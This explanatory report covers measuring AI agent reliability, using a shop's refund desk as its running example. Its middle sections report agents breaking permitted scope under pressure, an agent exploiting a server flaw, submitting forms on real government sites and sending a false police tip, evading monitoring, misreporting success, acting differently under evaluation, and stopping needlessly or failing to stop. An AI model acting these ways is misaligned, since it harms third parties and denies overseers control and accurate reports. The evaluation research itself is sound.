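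| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |

Across the models, capability ranges from 12.2% to 81.1% and adherence from 34.4% to 86.7%, but neither predicts the other well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores ten points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on adherence. The two models with the highest adherence are also the two least capable, so their adherence may be high only because they less often reached the point where continuing meant breaking a rule.

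The drop in completion rate when the tester adds the scope is a misleading measure of obedience. The rate fell by 71.7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 points for Trinity, but Trinity's rate was only 12.2% without the scope, so it couldn't have fallen by more than 12.2 points.

On average, the violation rate was only 0.4 points lower with the casual message than with the formal document, although individual models' rates differed by up to 11 points. A shop therefore shouldn't expect formal wording to make agents follow its refund policy better.

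### The judge's errors

The adherence figures depend on the judge, a Claude Sonnet 5 model that was given each task's scope and a list of forbidden actions but was not told which model it was grading. Caldwell and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgments twice. On 100 runs labelled by five people, the judge caught every violation but also flagged 9 of the 26 runs that the majority considered clean. At least one person had also seen a violation in eight of those nine. In the second check, one expert reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the main experiment without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert judged all 50 unflagged runs clean, as well as 14 of the 50 flagged ones.

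At that rate, about 93 of the judge's 331 findings are false alarms. Since it left 882 runs unflagged, it wrongly flags about 93 of 975 clean runs, or 9.5%. If the judge misses nothing, flags a share q of the runs without a code, and wrongly flags a share s of the clean ones, the true share of violations among those runs is

(q − s) / (1 − s)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, q is 49.2%, so the corrected share is (0.492 − 0.095) / 0.905, or 43.9%. Adding the runs in which it handed in the code raises the violation rate to about 62%, so its adherence is 38.1% instead of 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.8's adherence rises to 77.4%.

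The judge flagged 16 (9.3%) of the 172 runs in which Trinity did not hand in a code, about as many as false alarms alone would produce. The paper cites these runs as evidence that an agent can be too weak to finish a task and still break the rules. Trinity did break the rules in the eight runs in which it handed in the code, but the 16 flagged runs are weak evidence. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model, and a sample of 100 runs is too small to confirm this.

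Caldwell and colleagues warn that the design puts as much pressure as possible on the agent, because it can reach the goal only by going outside its permitted scope. They advise treating the violation rates as upper bounds for tasks that can be completed within the rules. All 30 tasks concern web applications, and the secret codes resemble those in hacking competitions, a similarity that could make an agent more or less careful. The refund desk can use the same design but has to measure its own violation rate.

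### Instructions to persist

Developers often tell agents to keep working until a task is complete. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested what this does when the rules make completion impossible. They wrote three office tasks:

- reduce a store of records to a size limit, when the agent may not delete enough of them
- release software that lacks a required approval
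- send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the company may not share

A program graded the final state. Four models attempted each task 16 times in each of six conditions.

The instruction to persist was a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, followed by up to six reminders when it tried to stop early. Four conditions added a simulated user who replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The silent user's reply was only a note that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, the delegating user said "I trust you", and the questioning user asked the agent to justify what it had just done.

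| Condition | Violations, three open-weight models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added instruction | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, told to persist | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Told to persist, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Told to persist, assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, delegating user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Across all four models, the instruction to persist doubled the violation rate, from 29.2% to 58.3%. On a separate set of hard optimisation problems, it raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. A team that tests its agent only on tasks with a permitted solution would therefore see this improvement without detecting the increase in violations.

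The evidence about users is less clear. Lee and colleagues conclude that only a questioning user brings violations back to roughly the level without the instruction. But for the open-weight models, the questioning and silent users differ by only eight violations in 144 runs each, which could easily be chance. Even with a silent user, the violation rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than with no user. When there was a user, the harness paused once for approval before the agent's first change to a file or database, and this pause may explain much of the improvement. There is stronger evidence that a delegating user is riskier than a questioning one, at least for the open-weight models (94 violations against 60).

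Asking the agent to keep notes on the basis for each decision also helped. Lee and colleagues tried this on three models. Across the three, violations with no user fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, although one model didn't improve.

These rates come from only three tasks, so they may not carry over to other work. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to resolve every customer's problem, the shop can easily test the effect of that sentence by running the impossible tasks with and without it.

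### Evidence from outside purpose-built tests

Agents also work around restrictions in tasks that were not designed to provoke this behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its model Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

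Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and the cases were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Other testers should do the same and run agents on copies of websites, where breaking a rule harms nobody.

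Lists of cases don't show how often a behaviour occurs, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives rates from 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. ScopeBench's violations are different behaviours, so its rates of 13% to 66% can't be compared directly with these. Still, the difference in rates is a reason not to use results from impossible tasks as forecasts for everyday work.

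Agents may also behave differently because they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

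An agent that believes ScopeBench is a test of hacking skill might go outside the permitted scope more often than it would for a real client. The shop can reduce this risk by writing its impossible requests in the same style as its ordinary ones and mixing the two.

### Choosing to proceed, redirect or stop

An agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on impossible tasks, so the test also has to include tasks that the agent should go ahead with. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) has 97 tasks on industrial quality control, in which each analysis depends on an earlier check. For example, an engineer has to confirm that a gauge measures accurately enough before using its readings to study variation. If a check fails, the agent should stop or take another route. At 40 decision points, the benchmark includes versions of the task with different data, and the agent should proceed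 in some versions and stop or take another route in others.

Thirteen models made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have proceeded, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or redirected. No model chose correctly in both situations at more than 7 of the 40 decision points. Many errors came after the agent had done the check properly. Agents correctly reported the result of the check in 272 cases where they should have stopped or redirected, but they stopped or redirected in only 71 of those cases.

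The 19% comes from a strict standard that counts any calculation the failed check rules out as an error, even if the agent's report disregards the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models judged 50% of the stop-or-redirect decisions and 75% of the proceed decisions to be right. In that sample, the gap between the two kinds of decision was 73 points under the strict standard and 25 under expert review. For a refund desk, the strict standard is better because a forbidden refund does harm whatever the agent writes afterwards, whereas an unnecessary calculation is usually harmless.

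Redirecting was especially rare. In the 18 tasks that had a legitimate alternative route, agents completed that route in 6 of 234 first attempts. The shop could test this with a kettle that is too old for a refund but still qualifies for a free repair. The right outcome would be to refuse the refund and offer the repair.

The default instructions didn't say that a justified stop would count as completing the task. When Peng and colleagues added this, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on stop-or-redirect decisions rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on proceed decisions fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's stop-or-redirect accuracy rose from 17% to 44%, with no loss of accuracy on proceed decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stop-or-redirect accuracy didn't change, and every model except Astra stayed below 50% on those decisions.

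Clear rules may help more than permission. In a second experiment, a prompt that stated the prerequisites raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on stop-or-redirect decisions by 25 points with almost no downside, but it lowered Astra's accuracy on proceed decisions by 42 points. In a separate set of life-science tasks, three GPT models that received a protocol made 62 of 72 stop decisions correctly. Those tasks differed in several other ways too, so the protocol may not fully explain the result.

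### Measuring needless stops

The shop can build the same kind of pair from the coffee machine. In both versions, the customer asks for $400 back in the same words. In one, the order record contains a supervisor's approval, so the agent should issue the refund. In the other it doesn't, so the agent should explain the rule and offer to hand over. With 20 such pairs and ten runs of each version, four agents might score as follows:

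| Agent | Right when the refund is approved | Right when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | 100% | 0% |
| Always hands over | 0% | 100% |
| Eager | 90% | 60% |
| Cautious | 60% | 90% |

The tester can get a single figure by multiplying the two rates within each pair and averaging the products over the pairs. This gives the chance that the agent gets both versions right, which is zero for the first two agents. If each of the other two agents has rates that stay the same from pair to pair, both score 54%.

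The shop can't choose between those two agents from the figure alone, because the choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose both agents' only errors are needless handovers and forbidden refunds, and the rates hold for all 200 requests a day. The policy rules out 8% of requests, or 16, and permits the other 184. The eager agent then makes about 18 needless handovers and 6.4 forbidden refunds a day, and the cautious one makes about 74 and 1.6. If a handover takes a colleague five minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50. The cautious agent is then cheaper if a forbidden refund costs the shop more than about $29.

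Agents probably stop needlessly more often on these borderline cases than on simple kettle refunds, so the shop should measure the two separately. It should also read the trajectories before counting a failure as a needless stop. An agent that refunds the wrong amount has made a different mistake, and one that asks a sensible question before issuing the refund hasn't stopped.

### Whether the agent knows it will fail

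An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can hand over the task before it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents can predict their failures by comparing each agent's stated confidence with its results. Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The tester sorts the N runs into groups with similar confidence and calculates

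calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (runs in group / N) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. It takes every possible pair of one successful and one failed run:

discrimination = share of these pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence

The Brier score reflects both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

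Many publications leave out the "1 −", in which case lower is better.

Suppose two agents, C and D, each succeed in eight of ten runs. Agent C reports 80% confidence in every run. Agent D reports 90% in the eight runs that succeed and 60% in the two that fail.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time. Agent D is underconfident when it succeeds (90% against 100%) and far too confident when it fails (60% against 0%), so it loses 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.20. Agent D is still more useful to the shop, because a rule that sends every request with confidence below 75% to a colleague would catch both of its failures. Agent C reports 80% every time, so its confidence can't be used to predict which two runs will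 fail. Calibration and discrimination can also improve separately, and recent models in the Princeton study were better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination.

Agent C's score of 0.50 counts each tie as half, which is the usual convention. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so Agent C would score 0 under it. If an agent answers in round numbers, ties will be common and how they are counted will matter.

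The Brier score also rises with the success rate, even if the agent cannot predict which runs will fail. An agent that always reports its own success rate p scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at 80% and 0.99 at 99%, so testers should compare the agent's score with this figure. Calibration scores, by contrast, tend to be too low in small samples. With ten runs in a group, chance alone lowers the score of a perfectly calibrated agent at 80% confidence by about 0.10 on average.

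Rabanser and colleagues ask for the agent's confidence after a task. This can help a manager decide which results to check, but it is too late to stop a wrong refund. The shop should ask just before the agent makes the payment. It should ask the same way in testing and with real customers, because the question itself may change what the agent does.

The wording of the question matters most when a task cannot be completed within the rules. If the shop asks how likely the agent is to complete the $400 refund, an agent that is about to ignore the limit can truthfully answer 95%. The shop should ask how likely the agent is to complete the refund within the rules, for which the right answer is close to zero.

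## How many tasks and runs a claim needs

Agent A from the earlier comparison succeeds in 75% of its runs on the shop's 100 tasks. The shop could measure that rate to predict how the agent would do on the same tasks again, or on the different requests customers will bring next month. The second prediction is much less certain, because the 100 tasks may happen to be easier or harder than those requests.

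*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy (NIST, *New Report*). A developer can use benchmark accuracy to check whether a change to the harness broke anything, but the manager of the refund desk needs generalized accuracy.

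### Two sources of error

Milletarì and Kundu treat a test as two draws. Someone draws a task from the population of possible tasks, and the agent then has some chance p of succeeding in each run at it. Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs at each, and τ² the variance of p between tasks. Then

variance of the measured success rate = (τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

and the standard error is the square root of this. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured rate.

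Agent A always solves 60 of 100 tasks, solves 30 half the time, and never solves the other ten, so its mean success rate is 0.75. If p is the success rate on a task, the average of p² is 0.675, and the variance in p between tasks, τ², is 0.675 − 0.75², or 0.1125. The variance between runs of the same task, p(1 − p), is 0.25 on the 30 uncertain tasks and zero on the rest, so it averages 0.075. Ten runs per task reduce its contribution to 0.0075. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the standard error includes both variances and is √((0.1125 + 0.0075)/100), or 3.5 percentage points. For a claim about only these 100 tasks, the variance between tasks no longer counts, and the standard error falls to √(0.0075/100), or 0.9 points.

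Many testers would instead treat the 1,000 runs as independent and calculate a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. That is too small if the claim covers new tasks, and too large if it covers only the tasks tested.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
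| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Going from ten runs per task to 100 adds 9,000 runs and barely improves the prediction for new tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error. The last row shows that 1.4 is the right answer when every run uses a different task.

The shop can estimate the standard error without knowing p. It can divide the standard deviation of the 100 observed pass rates by √100, which covers both sources of error. If the claim is only about the same tasks, it can estimate each task's p(1 − p)/N by p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), where p̂ is the task's observed pass rate.

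The share of the variance that lies between tasks is known as the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends for agent tests. For a single run by Agent A it is 0.1125/0.1875, or 0.6. The 1,000 runs are then worth

1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6) = 156

runs at 156 different tasks. For Agent B, which has the same chance on every task, the correlation is zero and all 1,000 runs count in full.

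Tests differ in how much results vary between runs of the same task. In each of two sessions, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs and solved ten in all eight. Treating one session's 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01. By the formula above, the standard error for new tasks would be about 3.0. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many agent configurations on four tasks. Differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. Repeats matter much more in that comparison, since a single run is weak evidence of which configuration is better.

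Neither standard error predicts the score of one new pass through the tasks, and *PhysDesignBench* (2026) notes the same limit for its own intervals. If Agent A attempts the 100 tasks once more, that pass adds 2.7 points of noise.

Since a family of close variants counts as one unit, 100 tasks built from 25 refund requests, with four variants of each, may give little more information than 25 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. The tester can average the results within each group and use those averages in the formulas above. Adding tasks does not make up for a mix that is unlike the shop's real requests.

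### Intervals for pass^k

The same method works for pass^k. The tester applies the unbiased estimator to each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 100 results by √100. For Agent A's pass^4 of 61.9%, with ten runs per task, the standard error for new tasks is about 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 71%. The standard error is larger than for the success rate because the uncertain tasks contribute 0.06 instead of 0.5, which is further from the 1 contributed by tasks the agent always solves.

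For the same tasks only, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate for a single task:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The bracketed term is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k runs share exactly r runs. Sets that share runs tend to succeed or fail together, so the estimator's average over all the sets is less precise. The estimator's variance is 0.0099 on each of Agent A's uncertain tasks, and the standard error over all 100 tasks is 0.5 points.

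In practice, the tester has to substitute the observed pass rate for p, which makes the variance estimate unreliable when that rate is near 0 or 1. A task with ten successes in ten runs gets an estimated variance of zero, yet an agent with a 75% chance of success would produce that record about 6% of the time.

When k equals the number of runs per task, each task scores either 1 or 0, so the usual standard error formula for a proportion gives the uncertainty in generalizing to new tasks. In the Thinkingbox test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5% has a standard error of √(0.475 × 0.525/507), or 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 52%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is safer when there are few tasks or the rate is near 0% or 100%.

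A tester can't, in general, work out pass^10 from three runs per task. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 25% chance on each task in the other half. A second agent always solves an eighth of the tasks, never solves another eighth, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. With three runs per task, both agents should pass all three runs on 21.9% of tasks, two on 28.1%, one on 28.1% and none on 21.9%. A tester couldn't tell them apart even with a million tasks, but the first agent's pass^10 is 2.8% and the second's is 12.6%.

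Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result. With n runs per task, the counts of successes determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but, outside special cases, no higher powers. They state it for pass@k, and it carries over because pass^k is simply the average of p^k. Anyone who publishes a figure beyond n is relying on an assumed distribution of difficulty. What the data do support is a range. For k larger than n,

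(pass^n)^(k/n) ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^n

so an agent with a pass^5 of 60% has a pass^10 somewhere between 36% and 60%, before allowing for the error in the 60%.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose an update to Agent A raises its chance of success on each of the 30 uncertain tasks from 50% to 70% and changes nothing else. Its overall success rate rises from 75% to 81%. If the shop compares the two rates as though they came from different tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from −3 to 15 points, so the shop can't rule out that the update made the agent worse.

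A paired comparison uses the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. The tester subtracts one version's pass rate from the other's on each task, then takes the standard deviation of the differences and divides by √M. Miller gives the variance to expect:

variance of the difference = (ω² + σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂) / M

where ω² is the variance between tasks of the true difference, σ₁² and σ₂² are each agent's average p(1 − p), and N₁ and N₂ are their runs per task. Here ω² is 0.0084, and the other two averages are 0.075 and 0.063. With ten runs each, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from 3 to 9, so the update helped.

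Repeats help far more in this comparison than in estimating a single agent's rate. Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that affects both versions, and most of what remains is run-to-run noise, which repeats reduce. With one run per task, the paired standard error would be 3.8 points, too large to establish a six-point gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in real results. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeats, by 8 with either one alone, and by 2 to 4 with both.

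Leaderboards often omit the results for individual tasks, so readers can't do this calculation. Wang's rule of thumb, when each task is run once, is that the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is about as large as the standard error of one agent's score. With 500 tasks and scores near 50%, that standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a lead of less than about twice that, or 4.4 points, is weak evidence that one agent is better.

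Run-to-run noise alone can put one agent a few points ahead of another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that, at the median noise level, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, and 36 for a one-point gain. These counts are for a fixed set of tasks, so a claim about new tasks may need more tasks as well.

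A small set of tasks can separate agents that differ enough. *DeltaScience* (2026) gave 11 agent configurations five runs at each of 65 scientific tasks. It resampled the tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the agents' results on a task together, and separated 45 of the 55 pairs of configurations.

To compare how many tasks two agents solve in every run, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved in every run and the other did not. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. These totals alone can't settle which model is more consistent, because the test result also depends on how many tasks they differ on. If they differ on 20 tasks, split 15 to 5, the chance that two equally good agents would split at least that unevenly is about 4%. If they differ on 100, split 55 to 45, the chance is 37%.

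### High reliability and rare violations

The formulas above don't work when an agent succeeds in every run. The estimated standard error is then zero, which would imply that the agent is certain to be perfect.

The right calculation starts from the chance of such a clean result. If the agent's true success rate is p, it succeeds in n independent runs with probability pⁿ. To show a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs that an agent at 99% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

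0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

Showing 99% reliability takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If one run fails, showing 99% takes 473 runs, provided the tester chose 473 in advance.

This test is hard to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true success rate of about 99.96%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent falls short of 99%.

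The calculation for violations is the same. If the agent commits no grave violation in n independent runs, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, which at 200 requests a day would be about four grave violations a week.

Only runs in which the agent could have broken the rule should count. If 60 of the shop's tasks give the agent a reason to refund more than $100, and it stays within that limit in one run of each, its violation rate on such requests could still be about 5%.

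New tasks are more likely than repeated runs to reveal a rare type of request that the agent mishandles. Suppose 1% of customers make a request that the agent always mishandles, and it never fails otherwise. If 300 runs each use a different task, the chance of missing the problem is 0.99^300, or 5%. If the test instead runs 30 tasks ten times each, the chance is 0.99^30, or 74%, because the nine extra runs of each task can't reveal a type of request that isn't in the test.

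In the worst case, repeating tasks does not tighten the bound for new requests. A thousand clean runs spread over 100 tasks would then exclude, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3%. The 0.3% bound still holds for the average rate on those 100 tasks. The correct bound for new requests depends on whether violations occur at random or in particular situations, and a test with no violations gives no information about that.

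### Dividing a fixed budget

Milletarì and Kundu leave the division of a budget to future work, but their formula is enough to work it out. Let a be the cost of writing and checking one task, b the cost of one run, and σ² the average of p(1 − p). M tasks with N runs each cost M × (a + bN). For a fixed total, the standard error for new tasks is smallest when

N = √((σ²/τ²) × (a/b))

The more a new task costs relative to a run, the more times each task should be run. Suppose a new refund task takes half an hour of a colleague's time, which costs $15, and a run costs $0.40. For Agent A, σ²/τ² is 0.075/0.1125, or two-thirds, and a/b is 37.5, so N is √(2/3 × 37.5) = √25, or five runs per task. If the shop already has thousands of checked tasks, it should run each one once, unless it also wants to measure consistency.

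The shop has $6,000 and its 100 existing tasks. It should begin by writing down the claims it wants to make and how precise they must be:

- the success rate on new requests, to within about five points
- pass^4
- any large drop under the seven altered conditions
- a rate of grave violations below 1%

Next, it should run about 30 of the tasks five times each to estimate σ² and τ². The estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed pass rates minus the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), where N = 5 here. With so few tasks the estimate is rough, but the N for the main test depends only on its square root, which reduces the effect of any error. These runs can count towards the main test if the agent and the tasks don't change.

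The most demanding claim then sets the number of tasks. Here that is the limit on violations, which needs 299 different tasks, so the shop has to write about 200 more. The formula gives the number of runs per task, N, but N must be at least as large as the k in any pass^k the shop wants to report. Five runs per task are enough for pass^4.

Tests under the altered conditions can use fewer tasks because those comparisons are paired. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose ω² is 0.02 and σ² is 0.075 in both versions. With 100 tasks and five runs of each version, the standard error is √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points, so the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about six points.

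With seven conditions, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect about 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The budget therefore also has to cover retesting the apparent worst condition on other tasks.

| Use | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check new tasks | 200 tasks at $15 | $3,000 |
| Baseline, including the trial runs | 300 tasks × 5 runs | $600 |
| Check that altered tasks keep the same right outcome | 700 at $0.50 | $350 |
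| Seven conditions, at the higher intensity | 100 tasks × 5 runs each | $1,400 |
| Worst condition again, with checks | 100 other tasks × 10 runs | $450 |
| Reserve for replacing excluded runs | 500 runs | $200 |

For Agent A, this plan gives a standard error of 2.1 points on new tasks, or an interval of about plus or minus four points, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones. Spending the entire $6,000 on more runs of the original 100 tasks would buy 150 runs of each but leave the standard error at 3.4 points.

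If none of the 300 tasks produces a grave violation, the shop can claim a rate below 1% for requests like those in the test. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need 2,995 different tasks, which would cost about $45,000 even with one run each. For a rule as simple as the $100 limit, the shop would do better to have the refund tool enforce it and spend the test budget on rules that software can't enforce.

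## Reporting the results and deciding whether they suffice

The shop's plan produces about 6,000 runs, and the shop must now report the results in a form the manager can act on. It could combine them into a single reliability score or report each measure separately. The Princeton study does both, and it is the most thorough attempt so far to describe an agent's overall reliability.

### The Princeton reliability profile

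Rabanser and colleagues' study, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, so its scores don't describe the best agents now available.

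Each agent attempts the 165 tasks in GAIA and the 26 valid airline tasks in τ-bench five times. It then repeats the tasks under three kinds of change. GPT-4o rewords each request five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The harness renames data fields and changes the format of dates and times. In a separate test, it makes 20% of tool calls fail. After each task, the agent states its confidence, and a model judge checks the trajectory for broken rules. The results yield twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

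The main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scale. On Princeton's results site, the agents with the lowest and highest reliability scores differ by 58 percentage points in accuracy (16.7% and 74.6%) but only 0.18 in reliability (0.69 and 0.87). The gap is smaller if we compare how much each shortfall from a perfect score shrinks. The more reliable agent has 70% fewer failures, and its reliability score is 58% closer to 1.

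Averaged over the 15 agents, the robustness ratio was 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for reworded requests. Agents therefore appeared to withstand faults better than rewording, but few of the faults reached them. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. With an initial fault rate of 20%, a fault reaches the agent in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a run with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing any fault, whereas every run in the rewording test had a reworded request.

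Some rewordings may also have changed the task. In one of the paper's examples, from a different intensity level, a customer's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", with the total given as three, which an agent could reasonably take to include hand luggage. So the comparison is weak evidence that wording matters more than faults, but it is a good reason to test both.

Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not consistently improve. On GAIA, confidence was a worse guide to which tasks would fail in some of the newest models than in older ones. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but for most models, setting aside the least confident runs helped no more than setting aside runs at random. This comparison is rough because it rests on 26 tasks. Still, the shop should measure how well its own agent's confidence predicts failure before using it to decide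 which refunds a colleague checks.

### A single reliability score

The study's overall score is the average of three of the four groups:

overall = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The reliability score is meant to be independent of ability, so an agent that completes fewer tasks can score higher. One agent on the results site completes 27.6% of its tasks and scores 0.76, the average of 0.76, 0.59 and 0.93. Another completes 52.8% and scores 0.73. An agent that always solves the same one task out of 20, takes the same steps each time and correctly predicts that it will fail the other 19 would get the maximum score of 1.

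Two agents' results on the airline tasks show how much the score can leave out. They come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* and *Claude 3 Haiku*, which covers a small model from 2024.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Overall score | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Runs that broke no rule | 35.9% | 93.6% |
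| Safety, reported separately | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku fails four times out of five and breaks a rule in nearly two-thirds of its runs, but it still scores 0.70. Its robustness is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's because its success rate was already low and had little room to fall when the conditions changed. Including safety as a fourth, equally weighted part of the score would widen the gap between the two models only from 0.18 to 0.24.

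A manager would learn more from simple counts. Each agent's percentages fit 78 runs, or three on each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five runs per task. If there were three, the consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 passed every run on 18 or 19 tasks, had mixed results on five, and failed every run on the other two or three. They also imply that Claude 3 Haiku passed every run on at most three tasks, had mixed results on seven, and failed every run on at least 16.

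The score also depends partly on accuracy, because its predictability part is the Brier score, which rises with the success rate. If an agent always reported 100% confidence, raising its success rate from 50% to 80% with nothing else changed would raise its overall score by 0.10.

Scores from different months may not be comparable. The March 2026 version of Princeton University's *Methodology* includes failed runs when it measures the consistency of resource use, while the final paper counts only successful runs. The correction to the outcome-consistency formula also raised scores on that measure, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 before the correction and now range from 0.55 to 0.87 on a slightly different set of models.

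Rabanser and colleagues call the equal weights a default and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their application. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters, and they concede that this makes the score incomplete. They chose their measures before running the experiments, so the results can't have influenced their choice.

One objection the paper answers is that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from that point. Until agents reach it, they argue, one that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. In an article on the earlier version of the study, they estimate that the distinction stops mattering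 at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work without supervision. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

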